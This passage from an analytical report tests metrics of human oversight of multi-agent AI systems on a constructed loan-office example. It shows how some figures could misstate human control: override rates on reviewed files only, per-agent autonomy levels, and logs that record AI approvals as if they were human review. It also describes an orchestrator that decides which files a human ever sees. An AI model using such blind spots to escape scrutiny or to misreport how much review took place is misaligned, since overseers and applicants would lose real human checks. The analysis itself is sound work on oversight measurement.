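- A measure passes the *review-removal test* if it shows more substitution when an AI takes over a check that a human used to make.

The splitting test matters because developers change the number of agents for engineering reasons. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), for example, covers when to use fewer subagents and move their work back into the main agent. Following such advice would not change the role of a lender's officer.

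Two cases put the measures through these tests. Both are constructed illustrations that build on the invented loan office.

| | Original office | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 1 | Orchestrator and 3 subagents | Orchestrator and 3 subagents |
| Recommended approvals and denials | 600 and 400 | 600 and 400 | 600 and 400 |
| Files the officer reviews | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Recommendations the officer reverses | 50 | 50 | 20 |
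| Final approvals | 630 | 630 | 620 |

In Case A, one subagent handles documents, one looks for fraud and one works out income. The orchestrator recommends approval only if all three clear the file, and its recommendations match the old software's. In Case B, the orchestrator also settles 900 files by itself and sends the officer only 100 of the 400 applications it would deny.

### How far agents delegate

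Some agents decide for themselves how to divide a job. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, describes how OpenAI's Codex lets the language model choose when to start a subagent, what to assign it and when to collect the result. Someone who inspects the code before launch can find the limit on delegation, but not how many agents will take part in a given job. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on authorization, likewise treats delegation chains as forming while the system runs.

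Default limits on delegation depth are fairly low. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, subagents can start their own subagents up to three layers below the main conversation. Normally at most 20 can run at once, but there is no limit on the total over a session. The experimental system in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) also has a default limit of three layers. Without such a limit, chains can run much deeper. One run in *Harness as a Language* (2026) reached depth 66 after 65 successive delegations. That paper counts the top-level agent as depth 1, so Claude Code's three layers of subagents would reach depth 4.

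Most of the published data count subagents, not the layers they form. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave three coding agents 354 programming tasks and let them delegate as they saw fit. The agents created an average of 6.7 subagents on easy tasks and 15.8 on hard ones. On the hard tasks of the most demanding benchmark, Claude Code averaged 134. The number also varies with the type of work. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation in office work, puts the average need at 8.6 subagents for tasks that only gather information and 2.3 for tasks that only edit.

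People also run several agents side by side. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex use, found that 67% of users with organizational accounts never had two agents working at once during a week in June 2026. Among OpenAI's staff the figure was 11%, and almost 29% ran five or more at once. These counts cover agents in separate conversations. OpenAI's later figures for its researchers also include the subagents that those agents start, so comparing the two would exaggerate the growth.

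### Case A: one AI becomes several

The officer in Case A sees the same recommendations and makes the same decisions as before, so the override rate stays at 5% and the switch fraction at 75%. Removing the AI would still change 150 decisions, and removing the officer would change 50.

This holds only if we remove all the AI agents together. Suppose the document subagent and the fraud subagent both detect a forged bank statement. Removing only one would leave the denial in place, because the other would still catch the forgery, but removing both could change the decision. If the lender removed the subagents one at a time and added up the effects, it could conclude that its AI had hardly any influence.

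The information share also stays at 0.27 if the lender counts the same AI variables before and after the split. But the lender may be tempted to count more afterward, because it can store the subagents' reports, whereas the old software worked out the same things internally and output only a recommendation. If the lender also counts the "irregular income" mark from the income subagent's report, the share drops to 0.16, as in the earlier example. Douer and Meyer's rule of including every automation variable avoids this problem in principle, but a lender would rarely have records of all those variables for the old software.

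#### Running time and turn length

Measures of activity change a great deal. Suppose the old software worked on each file for 6 minutes. Now the three subagents work in parallel for 3 minutes each, and the orchestrator then spends 1 minute on the summary. A turn lasts 4 minutes instead of 6, but the agents' combined running time rises from 6 to 10 minutes. The AI therefore appears less autonomous when measured by turn length but more autonomous when measured by running time.

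For the batch of 1,000 files, agent running time rises from 100 hours to 167 while the officer still works 50, so the ratio of agent time to human time rises from 2 to 3.3. A figure like OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday could rise for the same reason. *The Shift to Agentic AI* reports that the most intensive 1% of OpenAI's employees ran at least about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, while the median employee ran 2.5. A daily total above 24 hours is possible only because the study adds up the hours of agents that run at the same time.

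Anthropic called turn duration an imperfect measure of autonomy partly because subagents let more work happen at once, which tends to shorten turns. But when Li and colleagues ran each task with and without delegation, the average time was longer with delegation in 14 of 15 comparisons. Even when an agent solved a task both ways, delegation was faster in only 28% of cases. So researchers can't correct turn duration by assuming that subagents always shorten it.

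The same experiments show that activity can grow much faster than results. On the most demanding benchmark, subagents raised the number of commands Claude Code ran per task from 107 to 792, and the share of tests its programs passed from 46% to 49%. Across all tasks, delegation multiplied token use by 1.4 to 3.3, depending on the agent. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) similarly found that parallel subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points at up to 3.8 times the cost. These experiments aren't pure splitting tests, since the results differed somewhat. But the agent had the same task and no human help with or without subagents, so a measure of human involvement shouldn't have changed.

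Running time can be a poor measure of work done when an agent delegates to subagents. In one run, Kimi Code, a coding agent, had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for handling biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes it started 20 subagents and waited for all of them to finish. By the deadline, the subagents had run for about seven hours in total, but only two had reported back. The resulting program passed 92 of 440 tests.

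#### Task shares

A task share doesn't change when an agent splits its work among subagents, as long as the list of tasks stays fixed and each task is weighted by the time people spent on it before the AI arrived. If the AI does tasks that used to take people 27 of the 30 minutes they spent on a file, its share is 90%, whether one agent does those tasks or an orchestrator and its subagents do them together.

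A list made from the new system's log would give a different result, because the log contains steps that no officer ever performed, such as assigning work to subagents and reading their reports. If the lender added one step for assigning the work and three for reading reports, the AI's share would rise from 6 of 8 steps (75%) to 10 of 12 (83%).

*The Shift to Agentic AI* comes close to the sounder method. It sorts requests into a fixed list of task types by the result the user asked for, not by the tools the agent used. For a sample of users with individual accounts, a classifier also estimated how long an experienced person would need to complete each request without AI. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Splitting a request among subagents would not change its estimate, which depends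 only on the text of the request. The estimate per request could still fall if a user divided one large request into several small ones.

### The Owen value

The formulas that divide an outcome are harder to protect, because most of them treat every agent as a separate party. For example, under the two-key rule, a loan needs approval from both the officer and the software. After the software is split into three subagents, a loan needs approval from the officer and all three subagents. The orchestrator only combines the subagents' results, so it isn't a separate party.

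When everyone must agree, only the last party to join adds anything, so a party's Shapley value is the share of orders in which it joins last. With two parties, the officer's value is 1/2. With four, the officer is last in 6 of the 24 orders, so the value falls to 1/4. If the orchestrator could also block a loan, there would be five parties and the officer's value would be 1/5. The officer's power to stop a loan is the same in all three cases.

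The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, corrects this by treating some of the parties as a bloc. It counts only the orders in which the members of each bloc join consecutively. If the three subagents form a bloc, 12 of the 24 orders remain, and the officer is last in 6 of them, so the officer's share returns to 1/2. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the same calculation in two steps. The blocs first divide the total among themselves by the Shapley value, and each then divides its part among its members. Here the officer counts as a bloc of one, so the AI bloc gets 1/2 and each subagent gets 1/6.

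The fairness principles change accordingly. In the version given in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025), one requires equal treatment of equal members within a bloc, and another requires equal treatment of equal blocs. The splitting test needs the second principle, which stops an AI system from gaining weight just by having more parts.

Not every formula with blocs has this effect on both sides. *Necessary players and values* (2024) discusses the *quotient game property*, which requires a bloc's members to receive in total what the bloc would receive as a single party. The Banzhaf–Owen value, which averages over possible groups instead of orders, lacks this property. In the loan example, it would still give the officer 1/2 but would give each subagent 1/8, so the AI's total would drop from 1/2 to 3/8.

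Someone still has to decide who belongs to which bloc. Putting all the AI agents in one bloc makes sense for measuring how far AI has replaced people, but a lender dividing liability might prefer a separate bloc for each company's agents. If an outside company supplied the fraud subagent, there would then be three blocs and the officer's share would be 1/3. A lender could therefore make its officer's role look smaller by choosing how to group the agents.

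Researchers knew of this problem in voting long before AI agents. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, studied how far a player can change its measured power by splitting its votes among several identities. Suppose the software has three votes and the officer has one. If a loan needs all four votes, splitting the software into three one-vote agents raises its combined Shapley power from 1/2 to 3/4. If a loan needs only three votes, the undivided software can approve it alone, and the same split lowers its power from 1 to 3/4. The power drops because the formula counts cases where the officer joins two subagents against the third, which can't happen if the subagents always vote together.

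#### When the degree of responsibility moves

The degree of responsibility, 1 / (1 + k), depends on how many other things would have to change before the officer's choice decided the outcome. Under the two-key rule, splitting the software affects it only for some files:

| Files | What the parties found | Officer's degree before | Officer's degree after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 515 | Everyone approves | 1 | 1 |
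| 85 | Only the officer objects | 1 | 1 |
| 115 | Only the AI objects | 0 | 0 |
| 285 | The officer and the AI object | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 |

In the last row, the officer's degree depends on how many subagents object. If only the income subagent objects, one change is enough to make the officer decisive, as before. If all three object, three changes are needed and the degree falls to 1/4. After the split, the officer's average over all 1,000 files would be between 0.67 and 0.74, compared with 0.74 before.

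But the three objections may have a single cause. If the document subagent passes on a forged statement that makes the other two object, correcting that document would clear all three checks. An investigator who counts causes would leave the officer's degree at 1/2, while one who counts subagents would lower it to 1/4. The Shapley value has the same weakness on these 285 files, and it also drops on the 515 approved loans. Over the whole batch, the officer's average Shapley share falls from 0.485 to between 0.285 and 0.356, depending on whether the investigator counts subagents or causes.

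Measures of who can outvote whom also change if they count group members. The split increases the smallest group that can approve a loan from two parties to four, and reduces the share of people in it from half to a quarter. It is better to report that no group can approve a loan without the officer, because this is true both before and after the split.

### Case B: the officer sees 100 files

In Case B, the orchestrator approves 600 applications and denies 300 with no human check. The officer reviews the other 100, confirming 80 denials and reversing 20. Removing the officer would change 20 of 1,000 outcomes, or 2%, compared with 5% in the original office.

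To know what removing the AI would change, we need to know how the officer would have decided the 900 files that never reach the officer. Suppose the officer would have disagreed with the software on the same 200 files as before, and that 20 of these are the reversals and the orchestrator settled the other 180. Removing the AI would then change 180 decisions, up from 150. Both comparisons correctly show more substitution.

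The lender could estimate the 180 by having the officer decide a random 100 of the 900 files without seeing the outcome. If the officer disagreed with the outcome on 20, the estimate for all 900 would be 180, give or take about 70.

Records of only the reviewed files would make human control appear to increase when it had decreased. The override rate among these files rises from 5% to 20%, which looks like a more independent officer. If the officer kept every first verdict that differed from the recommendation, the switch fraction would fall from 75% to 0. A lender could publish both figures as evidence of strong human control in the same month that it stopped human review of 90% of its files. Dividing the reversals by all 1,000 files avoids this error and gives an override rate of 2%.

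#### The information share

For the information share, we again compare the uncertainty about the outcome with what remains once we know the AI's variables. The office now approves 62% of applications, so the uncertainty about the outcome, Z, is:

H(Z) = 0.62 × log₂(1/0.62) + 0.38 × log₂(1/0.38) ≈ 0.958 bits

The AI's variables now include its recommendation, Y, and its choice of which files to send to the officer, R. If the orchestrator settles a file, we know the outcome and no uncertainty remains. If it sends the file to the officer, there is a 20% chance of approval, which leaves 0.722 bits:

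H(Z|Y, R) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.722 ≈ 0.072 bits

human share = 0.072 / 0.958 ≈ 0.075

Leaving out the routing choice gives a larger number. We then know only that the software recommended denying 400 applications and that 20 of those applicants got a loan. That is a 5% chance of approval, which leaves 0.286 bits for each of the 400 files:

H(Z|Y) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.286 ≈ 0.115 bits

human share = 0.115 / 0.958 ≈ 0.12

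The officer makes the same decisions in both calculations. The higher figure includes uncertainty about which files get a review in the officer's share, although the orchestrator chooses those files. The share falls from 0.27 in both calculations, so the measure passes the review-removal test here, but a lender that leaves out routing would overstate the officer's share by more than half.

#### Hours and attention

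Human time may not change. If the officer goes from spending 3 minutes on each of 1,000 files to spending 30 minutes on each of 100, the lender's time records show 50 hours either way. The task share rises from 90% to 99%, since the AI now does all 30 minutes of the old work on 900 files and 27 minutes on the other 100. The share reflects the change because deciding was on the original list of tasks. If the lender had introduced a new human check on the AI's income figures and later given that check to another AI, the task share would not have changed, because no one did that check before the AI arrived.

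E in Aghion and Tirole's model, the chance that the officer knows enough to make an independent choice, must also be averaged over all files. With 30 minutes for each, the officer might be informed about 80 of the 100 files, or 8% of the total. If an audit of the original office had found that the officer understood 60% of files, E would have fallen steeply. If the officer had understood only 8% before, E would correctly stay the same, because the lender would have removed signatures but little judgment.

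Measures based on outcomes can also miss the removal of human review. If the lender had removed only reviews in which the officer never reversed anything, the officer would still change 50 outcomes and the information share could stay at 0.27, even though those reviews may have been careful and could have caught a new kind of error next year. Removing them does lower the degree of responsibility. In the original office, the officer makes the final decision, so every outcome depends on the officer's choice and the degree is 1 on all files. In Case B, it is 1 on 100 files and 0 on 900, for an average of 0.1.

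### When another AI is the approver

On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent's user may be another AI, so a subagent can rank low with no human involved. The income subagent in Case B could be at L4, with the orchestrator as its approver, or lower if the orchestrator directs it closely. It would rank the same if a person supervised every step.

The lender can avoid this error by grading the whole system according to the role of the nearest human. The system is then L5 for the 900 files on which the officer is at most an observer, and L4 for the other 100. This rule also passes the splitting test, because the system in Case A stays at L4, whereas grading each agent would produce four labels instead of one. A regulator that counts systems at each level would need the same rule, or companies could change the count by splitting or merging their software.

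In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) lists "agent-approving agents" among the newest practices in software engineering and argues that a single autonomy level can't describe someone who runs many agents. The most advanced arrangement he describes is a manager agent that delegates to helpers, checks their work and returns only the decisions a human must make. Case B works the same way, except that the orchestrator also determines which decisions a human must make.

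Approval records should therefore name the approver. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges the actions of subagents and reviews a finished subagent's work before the main agent gets the report. A log that recorded only "approved" would make the classifier's approvals look like human review. According to Anthropic's documentation, a message from another agent doesn't count as the user's approval when the software is waiting for permission. But a person can answer a subagent's request with a permission that lasts for the whole session, so one click may cover many later actions by several agents.

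*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation divides up a task and also transfers authority and responsibility. It distinguishes delegation from a human to an AI, from an AI to an AI, and from an AI to a human. All three occur in Case B. The lender delegates to the orchestrator, which delegates some work to the subagents and 100 decisions to the officer. The software therefore assigns the officer's work, even though an organization chart would put the officer above it.

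Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a *zone of indifference* from research on organizations, meaning the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. As a chain of agents gets longer, each agent can pass along a slight misunderstanding without correcting it. If the orchestrator asks for "regular income only", the income subagent may leave out freelance earnings without objection, and the orchestrator may then deny the loan because the income is too low. The log would contain two agents' work and an approval, but neither agent would have checked whether the rule made sense for this applicant.

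*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) examined 1,012 annotated records of several agents working together and found that about one assignment in sixteen was off-target. If each layer of delegation added errors independently at that rate, about 18% of assignments would be off-target after three layers (1 − (15/16)³). This is only a rough estimate because real errors may well be related, but it is a reason not to treat a longer chain of AI checks as a replacement for one informed person.

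Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should notice ambiguous requests and challenge them or ask for human verification. They also ask how many agents one expert can reliably oversee, a number that depends on the task in human organizations. Their paper presents a framework, not a measurement. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for transactions by AI agents, notes that they leave the framework's implementation open.

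### Which applicants get a human

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines how Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, applies to *multi-stage profiling*, where several steps, some automated and some manual, together affect a person. One of the five complications it raises is that an organization may fully automate decisions about some people even though its human involvement is adequate in general.

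In Case B, this happens to 300 of the 380 people who are denied a loan. However good the officer's review of the other 80 is, no human is involved in the decisions on those 300. The orchestrator can also send the officer a larger share of files from one group than from another. Suppose that 140 of the 400 proposed denials concern salaried applicants and 260 concern freelancers, and that the officer gets 80 files from the salaried group and 20 from the freelancers. The average chance that a proposed denial gets a human review is 25%, which hides the difference between 57% for salaried applicants and 8% for freelancers.

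The other difficulty is deciding where the decision occurs in a process with several steps. In Case A, a legal test based only on the officer's signature would miss that the income subagent had made the denial almost inevitable. The SCHUFA ruling and Colorado's definition of material influence both cover such earlier steps. Many jurisdictions outside Europe have similar default bans, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship.

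A legal test passes both of our tests if a court applies it to one applicant at a time and examines the whole decision process. The number of agents that prepared the file doesn't affect whether an officer had the facts and the power to change a denial. When the officer no longer sees an applicant's file, the result for that applicant changes at once.

### Tracing an effect through several agents

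When several agents act in turn, an investigator may want to know how much of one agent's effect passed through another. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) develops a method for this, using the example of an AI that suggests treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the AI suggested treatment C and the patient did badly. An investigator would usually ask whether the patient would have done better if the AI had suggested treatment E. A better result wouldn't prove that E is the better treatment, because the suggestion might only have prompted the clinician to step in.

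To separate these explanations, the method compares three versions of events:

1. The AI suggests E, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
2. The AI suggests C, as it really did.
3. The AI suggests C and keeps to its real actions afterwards, but the clinician acts as in version 1.

The *agent-specific effect* is the difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2, which is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician. Suppose a bad outcome would have been avoided in 40% of similar cases under version 1 and 30% under version 3. Most of the benefit of suggesting E would then come from the clinician's response.

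An older method, *path-specific effects*, switches off the AI's direct route to the outcome and measures the effect that remains. Triantafyllou and colleagues show how it can fail when decisions follow one another. In one example, a clinician ignores the AI's suggestions and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. A different first treatment changes the patient's condition, which changes what the clinician does next, but the older method always gives an effect of 0. The agent-specific effect can include the clinician's response because version 1 lets the patient's condition change.

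In the loan office, the method could show how much of the income subagent's effect on a denial passed through the orchestrator and how much through the officer. It measures effects through any chosen set of agents, so an investigator can put all the AI agents in one set, much as the Owen value puts them in one bloc. Splitting the software into more subagents would then not by itself change the measured effect. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) extends the approach by separating effects that pass through later agents' actions from those that pass through changes in the situation.

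The data a lender normally has aren't enough to calculate these effects. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that observed behavior generally doesn't determine the answer, so they need an extra assumption about how chance affects events. They tested the method in simulations, including one of sepsis care. In a simulation, the experimenter can replay the same case with a different suggestion. A lender could replay its software this way but not its officer, so it would have to estimate the officer's response from similar files on which the recommendation was different or hidden.

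### The measures compared

The table applies both tests to the main measures and includes the results from Cases A and B. Several of the measures that pass in the last column would detect a lost check only if that check used to change outcomes.

| Measure | Splitting test (Case A) | Review-removal test (Case B) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level of each agent | Fails: one label becomes four | Fails: the approver can be an AI |
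| Autonomy level of the whole system, by the nearest human's role | Passes: stays at L4 | Passes: L5 for 900 files |
| Task share, with a fixed list and baseline human time | Passes: 90% | Passes: 99%, because the check was on the list |
| Task share, with steps from the agents' log | Fails: 75% becomes 83% | Depends on which steps the log contains |
| Hours of human work | Passes: 50 hours | Fails: can stay at 50 hours |
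| Agents' running time, turn length and number of actions | Fails: can rise or fall | Fails: can stay the same |
| Override rate among reviewed files | Passes: 5% | Fails: rises to 20% |
| Override rate among all files | Passes: 5% | Passes: falls to 2% |
| Switch fraction among reviewed files | Passes: 75% | Fails: can fall to 0 |
| Decisions that change without the AI, or without the officer | Passes: 150 and 50, if all AI agents are removed together | Passes: 180 and 20 |
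| Chance that the officer is informed (E), over all files | Passes if the officer gets the same information | Passes if the officer understood the files before |
| Information share | Passes: 0.27, with the same AI variables | Passes: 0.075, or 0.12 without the routing choice |
| Degree of responsibility | Fails when several subagents object | Passes: 1 becomes 0.1 |
| Shapley value | Fails: 1/2 becomes 1/4 when all must agree | Passes: the officer gets nothing on 900 files |
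| Owen value, with all AI agents in one bloc | Passes: stays at 1/2 | Passes: the officer gets nothing on 900 files |
| Whether AI agents can settle a file without a human | Passes: they can't | Passes: they can on 900 files |
| Legal tests, applied to each applicant and every step | Passes | Passes: 300 denials have no human involvement |
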